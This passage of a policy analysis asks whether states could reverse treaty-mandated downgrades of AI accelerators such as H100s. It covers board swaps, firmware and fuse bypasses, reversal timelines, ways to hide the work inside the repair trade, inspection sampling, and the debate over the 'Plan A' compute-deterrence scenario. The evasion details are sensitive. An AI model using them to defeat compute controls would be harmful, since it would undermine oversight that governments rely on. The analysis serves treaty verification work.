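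In October 2023 the US Commerce Department removed link speed from its criteria and restricted chips by their computing performance instead, which covered both the A800 and the H800. The chips were too useful for training even at their reduced link speed, so the department had reason to restrict them whether or not anyone had restored the links. A treaty that only slowed the links between accelerators could run into the same problem, even if nobody managed to restore them.

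### What a fuse can guarantee

Limits inside the chip can sometimes be reversed. Ernicke reported in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* in November 2026 that a hobbyist had restored disabled memory and cores on the CMP 170HX, an NVIDIA cryptocurrency-mining card that uses the A100's die design, and that the full 80 GB worked on nine of the ten cards tested. Fuses look more dependable on the reduced chips, since shops that could replace a whole board apparently left the RTX 4090D's missing cores alone.

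A treaty therefore should not treat fuses as permanent. A core block or memory stack disabled by a fuse is still in the package, and it stays off only as long as the surrounding circuits work as NVIDIA intended. No inspector could be sure that a complex chip has no flaw that would let its owner switch the part back on.

The high success rate is a particular concern. Some disabled parts are defective and not worth restoring, but most of the disabled memory on these ten cards was usable. Ernicke points out that ten cards are too few to represent the whole model. But accelerators downgraded under a treaty would be even better candidates for restoration, because nearly all of them would have been working before the downgrade.

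It is harder to say how long a limit set by a fuse would last. The CMP 170HX's full 80 GB became available about five years after the card came out in 2021, but for much of that time few people had a reason to study an obsolete mining card. A government that wanted to restore its accelerators would start sooner and could accept ruining many of them in experiments. But a method that works on the A100's generation may fail on the H100, which has a different security design. The report also does not show that anyone could restore the A800's links, though it is a reason to be less confident in NVIDIA's assurances about chips of that generation.

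If a flaw were discovered during a treaty, it would be difficult to repair. NVIDIA could correct it in its next chip, but it can't rewire the dies it has already sold. Every downgraded accelerator with that flaw would become easier to restore at the same moment, including those that inspectors had already approved.

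## Which treaty downgrades a state could reverse

The Chinese shops did best where someone else had already done the hardest engineering. The RTX 4090 converters bought finished boards, and the firms that repair H100s usually fix a single fault in hardware whose design already works. There are far fewer documented cases of work inside the chip package.

The converters were trying to build a card that NVIDIA had never sold. A state reversing a treaty downgrade would have an advantage over them, because it would be rebuilding a product that NVIDIA had designed and tested, using existing firmware. The hard part would be getting back what the treaty had removed, which might be a cable, a board, a signed file or part of the silicon.

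### Missing links and board parts

The lightest physical downgrade removes equipment around the accelerators but leaves the accelerators themselves unchanged. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one version, in which operators would arrange their accelerators in "pods" of about 128. Links within a pod would stay fast, but special network equipment would limit traffic between pods to about 1 megabit per second, compared with 400 gigabits per second in an ordinary data center. The slow connection could carry the text going into and out of a finished model, but it would be far too slow for a training run spread over many pods.

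Their example is Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. In one common way of dividing up training, each pod works on different data and then sends the others its gradients, the corrections it has calculated for every parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, one set of gradients is about 6.5 trillion bits. Sending it takes 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second but 75 days at 1 megabit per second, and a training run needs many thousands of these exchanges.

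Developers who cheated could exchange gradients faster. If they compressed the gradients to one bit per parameter, an exchange would take less than five days instead of 75. If they also hid a radio link in each pod with the speed of a 5G phone, about 500 megabits per second, it would take under 14 minutes. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

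Scher and Thiergart rate this kind of limit as highly feasible within one to two years, provided that inspectors visit and cameras monitor the equipment. But they acknowledge that it would be very easy to undo, because the operator would only have to plug in ordinary switches and cables, as every data center does when it is built. Easy reversal is useful if the parties later agree to relax the rules. Scher and Thiergart think a restriction that has to last decades would need something more permanent.

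Destroying the surplus equipment would help, especially the chips that a repair shop can't make. An eight-module H100 baseboard carries four NVLink switch chips. To install 100,000 restored H100s in such servers, a state would need 12,500 baseboards and 50,000 switch chips. Without them, it could still connect the H100s through ordinary networks, but the links would be much slower.

The parties could also remove the connectors from the server modules. To reverse this, a state would need identical connectors, technicians to solder them on, and a working baseboard to test each module. The closest public case is the repair of an H200's power connector with pins from a spare. Power pins tolerate an imperfect joint, but each pair of NVLink wires on an H100 carries 100 gigabits per second. A poor joint there could slow or break a link even if the module started normally. There seems to be no public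 report of a shop replacing an NVLink connector. Missing power components would be easier to replace, because they are mostly standard parts and the state could identify them from an intact module.

A state might not need to restore the links. Ansari points to training methods that need much less communication, which startups have used to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small next to Llama 3.1, so losing the links would still put the state at a disadvantage, but that disadvantage could shrink as software improves.

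### A package on a weaker board

Suppose a treaty required the parties to move H100 packages to boards with weak power supplies and no NVLink wiring. To reverse this, a state would have to move each package again, as the converters do with thousands of gaming cards. There is no comparable evidence of converters moving the larger H100 package.

Firmware would be less of an obstacle for a state than it was for the converters. They needed firmware for a 48 GB card that NVIDIA had never released, but an H100 moved back to its original type of board could use its original firmware. NVIDIA has already signed that firmware, and any owner could keep a copy. The signature check that limits what converters can build would therefore do little to stop a state from restoring the original product.

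The state's main problem would be finding boards. It might have hidden some of the originals, or it could take good boards from modules whose packages had failed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that owners dispose of failed devices verifiably, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction, which would help limit the second source. The proposal is meant for future AI chips with special security hardware, but it would suit H100 modules too, since repair shops depend heavily on parts from dead cards.

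The state could also make new boards. The company that manufactured the originals would have the design files. Without those, engineers could take a board apart layer by layer and copy the wiring, and a state allowed to keep 100,000 working H100s would have plenty of samples. A copy might still fail, since wiring buried in the custom board of one converted RTX 4090 broke, and an H100 module carries more power and much faster signals. But once the state had a working design, it could reuse it for every board.

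The downgrade would also prepare a state to reverse it. To move 900,000 packages to weaker boards, the parties would have to train technicians, buy rework stations and learn how to heat an H100 package safely. They could destroy the equipment afterward, but the technicians would keep their skills. The work would also ruin some packages. If 5 percent failed in each move, the downgrade would destroy 45,000 packages, and moving all the rest back would destroy about 43,000 more.

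Cutting the NVLink wiring inside the original board might be better than moving the package. It would be much quicker, and a state would probably still need a new board to undo it. Nobody appears to have tested whether workers could cut these wires without damaging the power supply or other connections.

### Firmware limits

An owner could restore an H100 slowed by new firmware without new parts, but would need the old signed file and a way to make the GPU accept it. More simply, owners could choose not to install the update, as Scher and colleagues point out. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that each accelerator was running the new firmware, and keep checking.

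The usual defense against old firmware is roll-back protection, which makes a chip reject any version older than the one it has. Scher and Thiergart say that the H100 appears to have this feature but that it is probably not secure enough for a treaty, so new chips might be necessary.

Under a licensing system, the firmware would let the accelerator run at full speed only with a current license, signed by a regulator or the other party to the treaty and valid for a fixed time or amount of computing. In one RAND proposal described by Ansari, a GPU whose license expired would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. This limit would not lapse with time, so an owner without a new license would have to defeat the licensing system or load firmware that lacks it.

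Scher and Thiergart think such licenses are very unlikely to withstand a state on current chips, although cameras that would reveal tampering might make the licenses useful. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their work, part of the weakness is that chipmakers did not design current security to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key, the secret number it uses to prove its identity. An attacker with the key could send false reports in the chip's name, for example about its location.

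The publicly known cases of broken firmware limits involve gaming cards. There appear to be no public reports of one on an H100, whose security processor works differently. H100s are also much rarer and more expensive, which makes them harder for hobbyists to experiment on, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that their protections are strong.

### Memory and core blocks inside the package

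The parties could use fuses to switch off parts of the package, or they could physically destroy those parts. A state might recover parts that were only switched off, as a hobbyist did with the disabled memory of the CMP 170HX mining card. Doing the same with an H100 would require finding a weakness in that chip. The state would need skilled researchers, laboratory equipment and a supply of accelerators that could be ruined in the process, but it would not need new memory or boards.

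A state could also edit the circuits directly with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that can reroute connections on a die by cutting and adding microscopic amounts of material. Ansari accepts that governments can do this, but considers it economically implausible for thousands of chips, because someone would have to edit each one separately. The greater danger is probably that a laboratory would open a few dozen chips, learn how the protection works, and find a way around it that needs no editing.

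Physically removing HBM would be much harder to reverse. The state would need replacement stacks and would have to fit them into used packages. The repair company Ensei advertises this service, but nobody has publicly shown that it works.

A state with its own packaging industry could try removing the die and building a new package around it. No public report describes anyone doing this with an H100. Even if it worked, the new package would need HBM, which is scarce, and the state might get more computing power by using the same stacks in new accelerators.

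Destroyed core blocks would be beyond repair, since replacing them would mean making a new die. But nobody has shown how to destroy selected blocks inside a finished, packaged chip without ruining the others.

### Making chips resist their owners

Many treaty designs would let surplus accelerators run finished AI models (inference) but not train new ones. Scher and Thiergart considered whether new firmware, better chip security and licenses could limit existing chips to inference. They concluded that this would probably require hardening the chips during manufacturing, and it is too late to do that for chips already in use.

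Training and inference are hard to separate, partly because they use similar mathematics. Training depends on backpropagation, which works backward through a model to calculate how each parameter should change. Like inference, it consists largely of matrix multiplication, so a chip that can do one has most of what it needs for the other. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of a ban on backpropagation as low and say that it may be impossible.

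Buying chips made for inference does not solve the problem either. Scher and Thiergart cite a blog post about training on Amazon's Inferentia inference chip. MIRI says that newer inference chips, such as Groq's, would probably be inefficient at training large models, if they worked at all, but that a determined state might use them anyway. A treaty would need chips deliberately designed to make training impractical.

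Sealing existing accelerators is a more promising idea for board-level downgrades. Aarne and Petrie study "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a secure processor beside the AI chip checks how it is used and a tamper-resistant enclosure protects both. They hope owners could recall some existing chips and add this equipment. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

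For a downgraded H100, the enclosure might be more useful than the processor. A technician would have to open the enclosure to reach the package's solder joints, and if opening it destroyed the chip, there would be no working chip to move to a better board. However, Aarne and Petrie do not expect the first enclosures to be completely tamper-proof against an owner with unrestricted access, so they would also use random inspections.

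Ansari argues that the standard should depend on the adversary. Commercial companies mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or licensing. Well-funded non-state groups can also attack selected chips physically, for example by disturbing the voltage when a chip checks its license. Governments have laboratories that can open chips and edit their circuits. Making cheating cost more than compliance is enough against companies and non-state groups. Against governments, Ansari thinks the realistic aim is to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, which inspectors could find by examining chips or comparing them with a registry.

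This approach suits board-level downgrades less well than changes to the die. Ansari's reassurance about governments assumes that chips are difficult to edit one at a time, but a repair shop can move a GPU to another board in a few hours with relatively cheap equipment. Evidence of tampering also matters mainly when a state is cheating in secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detecting secret violations of their draft treaty does not prevent open ones. A state that had publicly left the agreement would have no reason to care what inspectors could find.

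Future chips could be much better protected. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each die. Each block would control a simple but essential circuit, such as one that routes data. The block would generate a random number and send it to an outside authority, which would return a signed license for that number. If the signature was valid, the block would add to its usage allowance. The allowance would start at zero whenever the chip was switched on and fall with each operation, and the block would stop its circuit when the allowance ran out. An old license would not work because the block would have generated a new number.

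To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of a die like the H100's. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors looks tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. But even blocks ten times as large would take up only about 5 percent of the die, so size alone is unlikely to make the idea impractical.

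A mistake shared by all the blocks would be more serious, because it could unlock a whole product line. Petrie therefore recommends using several designs within each chip, some with different kinds of cryptography and some with no cryptography.

Nobody can add these blocks to an existing H100. Petrie acknowledges that new hardware takes years to design and that replacing older accelerators takes even longer. The off-switches could strengthen a treaty as older chips wear out or lose their value, but in its first years the treaty would depend on what the parties could do with existing stocks.

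### From a workshop to a state

It is tempting to conclude that if a small shop can move a GPU to another board, a government could restore any board-level downgrade. That conclusion depends on five claims:

1. Shops can move GPU packages between boards and get them working.
2. H100 packages can survive the same process.
3. A state could obtain enough full-capability boards and suitable firmware.
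4. It could organize the work on a much larger scale than the shops.
5. It could install the restored modules in systems that use their full capability.

Good evidence shows that shops can move packages on gaming cards. For the H100, the evidence is that its solder joints are similar and that repair firms have relevant experience. One of those firms began repairing AI chips after years of repairing gaming GPUs, which suggests that much of the skill transfers to accelerators.

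A state could tolerate a failure rate that would bankrupt a rework shop. The example state with 900,000 downgraded H100s could ruin eight packages for every one it restored and still double its permitted computing power. A low success rate would make the work slower and more expensive, but would not necessarily stop it.

The argument is weakest for boards, because the shops had suppliers that a state might not have. Working donor cards also gave the shops most of their other parts, including the memory. A treaty could require the destruction of surplus H100 boards, but a state might hide some. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an early system of nuclear inspections focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Inspectors overseeing the destruction of boards would face the same problem with undeclared boards.

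A treaty might also leave a large repair industry in place. At the repair rate Reuters's sources gave, the 100,000 H100s the state could legally keep would need roughly 2,000 to 4,000 repairs a month. Most repairs would not involve a new board, but the state would have a legitimate reason to employ technicians and stock spare parts. Negotiators could require the return of every broken board before allowing a replacement.

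A government could easily find the people and money. China has many experienced repairers and board makers, and BNN Bloomberg, citing tenders, reports that its government and military have been buying restricted NVIDIA chips. The United States has fewer such shops, but it might get help from NVIDIA, which knows how the boards, firmware and fuses were designed. Ordering NVIDIA to help could save American engineers months of work that Chinese engineers would have to do themselves.

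Getting the accelerators back into use could be harder than repairing them. A converted gaming card goes into an ordinary server slot, while an H100 server module depends on the equipment around it. The shops' experience provides little evidence about how hard it would be to rebuild a large system after its switches and cables are destroyed under a treaty.

The workshop evidence is strong evidence that a state could reverse a downgrade if it still had suitable boards and the systems they fit into. It is much weaker evidence if the treaty has destroyed both and the state can't make replacements. China's ability to make H100 boards and the United States' ability to get them from NVIDIA's suppliers matter more than soldering skill.

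### How the downgrades compare

In the table below, "shown in practice" means people have publicly done essentially the same job on the same kind of hardware. "Plausible" means they have done something similar, and the remaining obstacles are mainly parts or ordinary engineering. "Not shown" means reversal would require a discovery or a manufacturing process that nobody has publicly demonstrated, though it may still be possible. The ratings are for the H100 except where the table mentions gaming cards.

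| Downgrade | What a state would need most | Closest public case | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove fast network equipment between servers | Replacement switches and cables | Ordinary data-center installation | Shown in practice |
| Halve the memory of gaming cards | Memory chips, suitable firmware and sometimes new boards | 48 GB RTX 4090 | Shown in practice |
| Remove power parts from the module | Standard components and an intact module to copy | Power connector repair on an H200 | Plausible |
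| Remove NVLink connectors from the module | Identical connectors and a baseboard for testing | Power connector repair on an H200, which is less demanding | Plausible |
| Move the package to a weaker board | Full-capability boards | Board changes on RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s | Plausible |
| Limit speed or power through firmware | The old signed firmware and a way past roll-back protection | Firmware bypasses on gaming cards | Plausible |
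| Switch off HBM or core blocks with fuses | A weakness in the H100's security | CMP 170HX, which has the A100's die design | Not shown |
| Remove or damage HBM | New memory stacks and a packaging plant | HBM recovered for Huawei from easily separated packages | Not shown |
| Physically destroy core blocks | A new die | None | Not shown |

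## How long a reversal would take and what others could see

A state could plausibly move H100 packages back to full-capability boards, but a treaty depends on how long it would take to move hundreds of thousands of them. The public figures come from repair shops and gaming-card factories. They support only a rough estimate, and several of its inputs are guesses.

### A simple model

Reversal time has two parts:

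reversal time = set-up time + (chips processed ÷ chips processed per month)

Set-up covers everything a state must do before steady production, such as obtaining boards, learning to heat the packages safely and training technicians. Some chips will not survive the work, so

working chips = chips processed × yield.

At a yield of 90 percent, for example, a state would have to process one million chips to get 900,000 working ones.

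In the table, "reported" means a journalist or someone in the trade gave the figure, "inferred" means it follows from reported facts, and "assumed" means it is a guess made for the calculation.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to process | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
| Chinese firms repairing AI chips | About 12 | Reported by two of the firms |
| Repairs per firm | 500 a month | Reported by one firm as its maximum, assumed for the rest |
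| Output of a large conversion line | 2,000 a day | Assumed, based on a press estimate for gaming cards |
| Work per chip | 2 hours | Reported for one gaming card, assumed for accelerators |
| Technicians | 4,000, each working 2,000 hours a year | Assumed |
| Yield | 99 percent for gaming cards | Reported by one shop, unknown for H100 packages |
| Set-up time | Months rather than weeks | Inferred from the growth of one repair firm |

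Three examples show how widely the answers vary before set-up time.

If the existing repair firms did all the work, twelve firms handling 500 chips a month each would process 6,000 a month, so a million chips would take about 14 years. Most of the firms probably handle fewer than 500, which would make it take longer.

A line that handled 2,000 chips a day would need 500 days to process one million. That rate is a cautious reading of the shaky estimate that Fox and Lion summarized for all Chinese factories combined. It is about 15 times the rate Tom's Hardware reported for a single factory.

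The last example estimates the time from the labor required. GamersNexus watched a shop convert a gaming card in two hours. At that pace, converting a million chips would take two million hours, or 1,000 technician-years, so 4,000 technicians would finish in three months.

### Which input matters most

The first example takes more than 50 times as long as the last, and nearly all of the difference comes from the number of workers. Yield affects the time much less. If it fell from 99 to 50 percent, the state would lose a lot of hardware, but processing would only take about twice as long because it would need about twice as many chips for the same result.

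The repair firms are small because few broken H100s need repair, so their output is a poor guide to what a government could do, since it can choose how many people to assign. A workforce of 4,000 would be large for a repair business but ordinary for an electronics factory.

Once a state has enough technicians, the supply of boards and its capacity to test finished modules will limit how many chips it can rework each month. If suppliers delivered 20,000 suitable boards a month, reworking a million chips would take 50 months, however many technicians the state had.

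Testing is a smaller obstacle. The 4,000 technicians would finish 16,000 modules each working day. If each module ran for 24 hours in an eight-GPU server, the state would need 2,000 test servers, about eight times as many as one Shenzhen repair firm's test room can hold.

Set-up time then becomes the largest part of the total. If a state needed a year to get boards into production and three months to do the rework, adding technicians would barely shorten the 15 months. The repair trade gives some indication of how long the other parts of set-up take. The firm that claims 500 repairs a month reached that level in well under a year, going by the dates in BNN Bloomberg, but it was repairing boards that already existed.

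### Why server modules may be slower

The two-hour figure is for a gaming card whose parts were already on the bench. An H100's package is larger and more delicate, so it would probably need slower heating. A careful workshop would also check more between steps, because a mistake would cost about ten times as much.

The H100 would be easier to rework in one respect, because its memory moves with the package. A plant that received boards with everything else in place would have to attach only one large part, instead of the 25 on a converted RTX 4090.

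Nobody has published a time for this job, so the figure of two hours per module is a guess. If each module took eight hours instead, the same 4,000 technicians would need a year, but 16,000 technicians could still finish in three months. Slow work alone would therefore not protect a treaty against a state that could hire and train more people. A low yield would protect it better, but only if the state had few packages to spare.

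### Partial reversal and uncounted chips

A state could gain a great deal by restoring only a small share of its downgraded chips. Suppose it keeps 10 percent of its accelerators at full capability and downgrades the other 90 percent until they are of negligible use for advanced AI. If it then restores a tenth of the downgraded chips, its usable capacity rises from 10 to 19 percent of the original, almost twice what the treaty allows.

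For a stock of one million, that means restoring 90,000 chips. If every chip worked, the 4,000 technicians would need six working days, and a line handling 2,000 a day would need 45 days. Even the twelve repair firms would need only 15 months at their most optimistic rate, so the 14-year figure is much less reassuring than it looks.

Uncounted chips have a similar effect. If 5 percent of the original stock escapes the count, a state that should have 10 percent has 15 percent, one and a half times the intended amount. These chips also need no boards or technicians, so their reversal time is zero. The table shows how both problems grow as the permitted share shrinks.

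| Share of stock kept at full capability | After restoring a tenth of the downgraded chips | If 5 percent of the stock was never counted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 55 percent (1.1 times the limit) | 55 percent (1.1 times) |
| 25 percent | 32.5 percent (1.3 times) | 30 percent (1.2 times) |
| 10 percent | 19 percent (1.9 times) | 15 percent (1.5 times) |
| 5 percent | 14.5 percent (2.9 times) | 10 percent (2 times) |

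A state might both hide chips and restore downgraded ones. If the limit were 10 percent and the state hid 5 percent of its stock, 85 percent would remain to downgrade. Restoring a tenth of that would bring the state to 23.5 percent.

The calculation also depends on what "negligible" means. If each downgraded chip kept a tenth of its usefulness for advanced AI, 900,000 of them would add as much capacity as 90,000 full H100s, even if none were restored. They might add less in practice, because weak chips are harder to combine in one training run, but negotiators would still have to count the capacity left after the downgrade as well as the capacity a state could restore.

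### What could give a reversal away

Other governments can respond only to what they notice, so set-up time helps them only if it leaves visible signs. A state might spend a year designing boards and training people in secret, then rework its chips in three months. The reversal would take 15 months, but other governments would have at most three months' warning, and less if nobody noticed the first modules leaving their data centers.

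Boards and parts are probably the best things to monitor. A state restoring 90,000 server modules would need that many boards, along with baseboards and tens of thousands of NVLink switch chips. Ordinary power components have thousands of other uses, but an order for NVLink switches or H100 connectors would be hard to explain if the parties are supposed to be reducing their stocks. Trade records might reveal imports, but they would help much less if a state made the parts itself.

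*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, named after anti-money-laundering checks, proposes combining trade records with other public data, including building permits, job advertisements, electricity and water use, and satellite images. A strange job advertisement is weak evidence on its own, but a firm that hires hundreds of rework technicians, leases an industrial building and imports server parts in the same few months is more suspicious.

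Some of these signs would be much weaker for rework than for a new data center. Testing 16,000 H100 modules at a time would draw about 11 megawatts at full power, not counting the rest of the servers, and a large factory could draw that much for unrelated reasons. Running the restored chips would be harder to hide, since 90,000 H100s at 700 watts each draw 63 megawatts. But if the chips had already been running at 300 watts each on weaker boards in the same buildings, they would draw only 36 megawatts more than before, which an operator could attribute to new equipment or busier customers.

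Moving the chips also risks exposing the reversal. Workers would have to take tens of thousands of modules out of servers, transport them and bring them back, and the data centers' customers might notice the interruption. The state could move fewer modules by reworking them inside the data centers, but it would then need technicians and equipment at many sites.

### Cover from the repair trade

A legal repair industry would let a state explain much of this activity as repair work. Bare packages and stripped boards are not evidence of a treaty violation in shops like those GamersNexus visited. Technicians could practice on broken accelerators, and engineers could order a few hundred boards as spares.

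A state could hide preparation within the repair trade much more easily than it could hide mass production. To restore 90,000 chips in a year, it would have to process at least 7,500 a month, more than all twelve repair firms would handle even if each repaired 500. An increase on that scale should stand out to anyone with reasonably good records of the trade.

A slow reversal would be harder to catch. The state's permitted H100s would need 2,000 to 4,000 repairs a month. If inspectors could not detect an extra 10 percent, the state could restore 200 to 400 chips a month without being noticed. That is at most 4,800 a year, or about 5 percent of its permitted capacity. At that top rate, restoring 90,000 chips would take almost 19 years, and most H100s would be obsolete or broken by then.

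Gaming-card factories could also hide the work, because their staff already move GPU packages routinely. An inspector who saw H100 packages on the benches would know something was wrong, but satellite images would not show the difference.

### Custody, destruction, registration and sampling

The parties could address the movement of chips directly through custody, keeping downgraded accelerators in monitored buildings and letting universities, companies and other owners use them remotely. A technician would have to take a module out of its server to rework it, and inspectors could count the modules to check that none were missing. Owners would lose the convenience of having the hardware on site.

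Holding the hardware in a third country would also slow down a state that expelled the inspectors, because the state would first have to recover it. But the owners would then depend on a foreign government for power, network access and data security, which many would refuse to do.

Location tracking might serve part of the same purpose for scattered chips. BNN Bloomberg reports that Republican and Democratic lawmakers introduced bills in 2025 to require it for exported chips, and that the Trump administration supported the idea. Their concern was smuggling, but a treaty body could also use tracking to ask why a downgraded module had moved to a workshop. However, a chip sends no location data when it is switched off, and a state might fake the data from other chips.

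Destroying the removed parts would lengthen set-up time, which, judging by the model, is where a well-organized state is most vulnerable. Inspectors should match every downgraded package with the remains of its original board, because missing boards matter almost as much as missing chips. If the example state hid 5 percent of its 900,000 surplus boards, it could restore up to 45,000 chips without making any new boards. Its usable capacity would rise from 10 percent of the original stock to as much as 14.5 percent.

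Registering rework firms would establish what normal repair looks like. Each firm could record the serial numbers of modules it received and returned, account for spare boards, and hand over dead packages. The known AI-chip repair firms are few enough to register, though they may not welcome it. Registration would do little against a secret government workshop. It would mainly prevent a state from passing off that workshop's purchases and staff as part of the ordinary repair trade.

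Sample inspection is surprisingly powerful against a large reversal. If a share *f* of the downgraded chips has been restored and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one restored chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Inspectors would need to sample 29 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding a restored one if the state has restored a tenth of the stock, and 299 if it has restored 1 percent. Even a few hundred checks would therefore pose a serious risk of detection to a state that had restored a significant number of chips, particularly since inspectors can recognize many board-level changes by eye.

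The formula works only if inspectors can sample from the entire stock. A state would try to keep restored chips out of the sample by reporting them as lost or scrapped, so inspectors would need to see the remains of every chip removed from the register. They would also need to visit often. Annual visits would be no use against a reversal that takes three months, and even between monthly visits, a well-prepared state could restore a tenth of its chips.

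### The dispute over Plan A

A wider debate in 2026 was about what happens to computing capacity when an agreement collapses. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it aims to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040 so that the world has time to prepare.

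Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them in data centers that both sides can audit. The plan does not reduce the number of chips, and computing power would keep growing while the agreement held back improvements in software.

Tom Davidson objects to this in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software with little human help. Davidson calculates from the plan's figures that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about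 25 times as fast as without the plan, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year might take two weeks in the first case and a day in the second.

One reader, replying to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, disputes the shortest times because some research steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to run, extra computers can't shorten it. This is a good reason to doubt that a year of progress would fit into a day, though the explosion could still be much faster than with fewer chips.

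If the example state restored all its downgraded chips, it would have ten times its permitted capacity and, by the same estimate, could go through an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If it restored a tenth of them, it would have 1.9 times its permitted capacity and the explosion could be about 1.6 times as fast. The 1.6 figure assumes the estimate holds for such a small increase in capacity, which nobody has shown.

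Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to guard against collapse. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. Each side's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working. If one country broke the agreement, the other could stop the messages and destroy its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed a broader form of deterrence, in which states would sabotage a rival's aggressive attempt to dominate AI.

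Davidson doubts that a government could detect a violation and destroy the data centers within days, but worries most that it would choose not to. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centers only by accepting the loss of its own. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here discourage a government from enforcing the agreement. Chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, since the cheater could otherwise rebuild quickly. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but leave a disastrous decision to a system that might be wrong.

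Under the plan, countries would keep some chips outside this threat, in "cold storage". These would be divided roughly as computing hardware was before the agreement, with 80 percent in the United States and 8 percent in China. In 2040 the United States would have less than twice China's active capacity, but if both sides' data centers were destroyed, its advantage would rise to ten to one. This would give China another reason not to carry out its threat.

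Other critics question the politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and that making data centers vulnerable does not necessarily make an agreement stable. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, but thinks this could be solved if the economic benefits were large enough.

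Davidson leans toward limiting hardware first and letting software advance slowly. Governments could add computers later if this proved safer, but they would struggle to get rid of valuable data centers once they had built them. Downgrading the chips might make cutting back easier to accept, because owners would keep something useful.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested destroying many existing GPUs along with the factories and machines that make new ones. The reader thought rebuilding the industry and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would matter more in a world with little other computing power. The reader answered that spies would probably find such a project and that most of its GPUs would fail after about five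 years.

Restoring downgraded chips would matter more after deep cuts. In a world with vastly more hardware, 90,000 restored H100s would hardly change the balance, but they would be a major violation of a limit of 100,000.

Downgrades have one advantage over Plan A's active data centers. A state leaving Plan A could misuse its chips immediately, while a state reversing downgrades would have to rework its chips first. If others noticed at the start of a three-month reversal, they would have weeks to negotiate, impose sanctions or begin restoring their own chips, rather than having to decide within days whether to destroy most of the world's computing power.

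That last response would favor whichever side could work faster. If both countries started on the same day, and one needed three months and the other a year, the faster one would have its full stock back nine months before its rival. Each government would therefore want to know the other's reversal time as well as its own, and would have a reason to shorten its own in secret.
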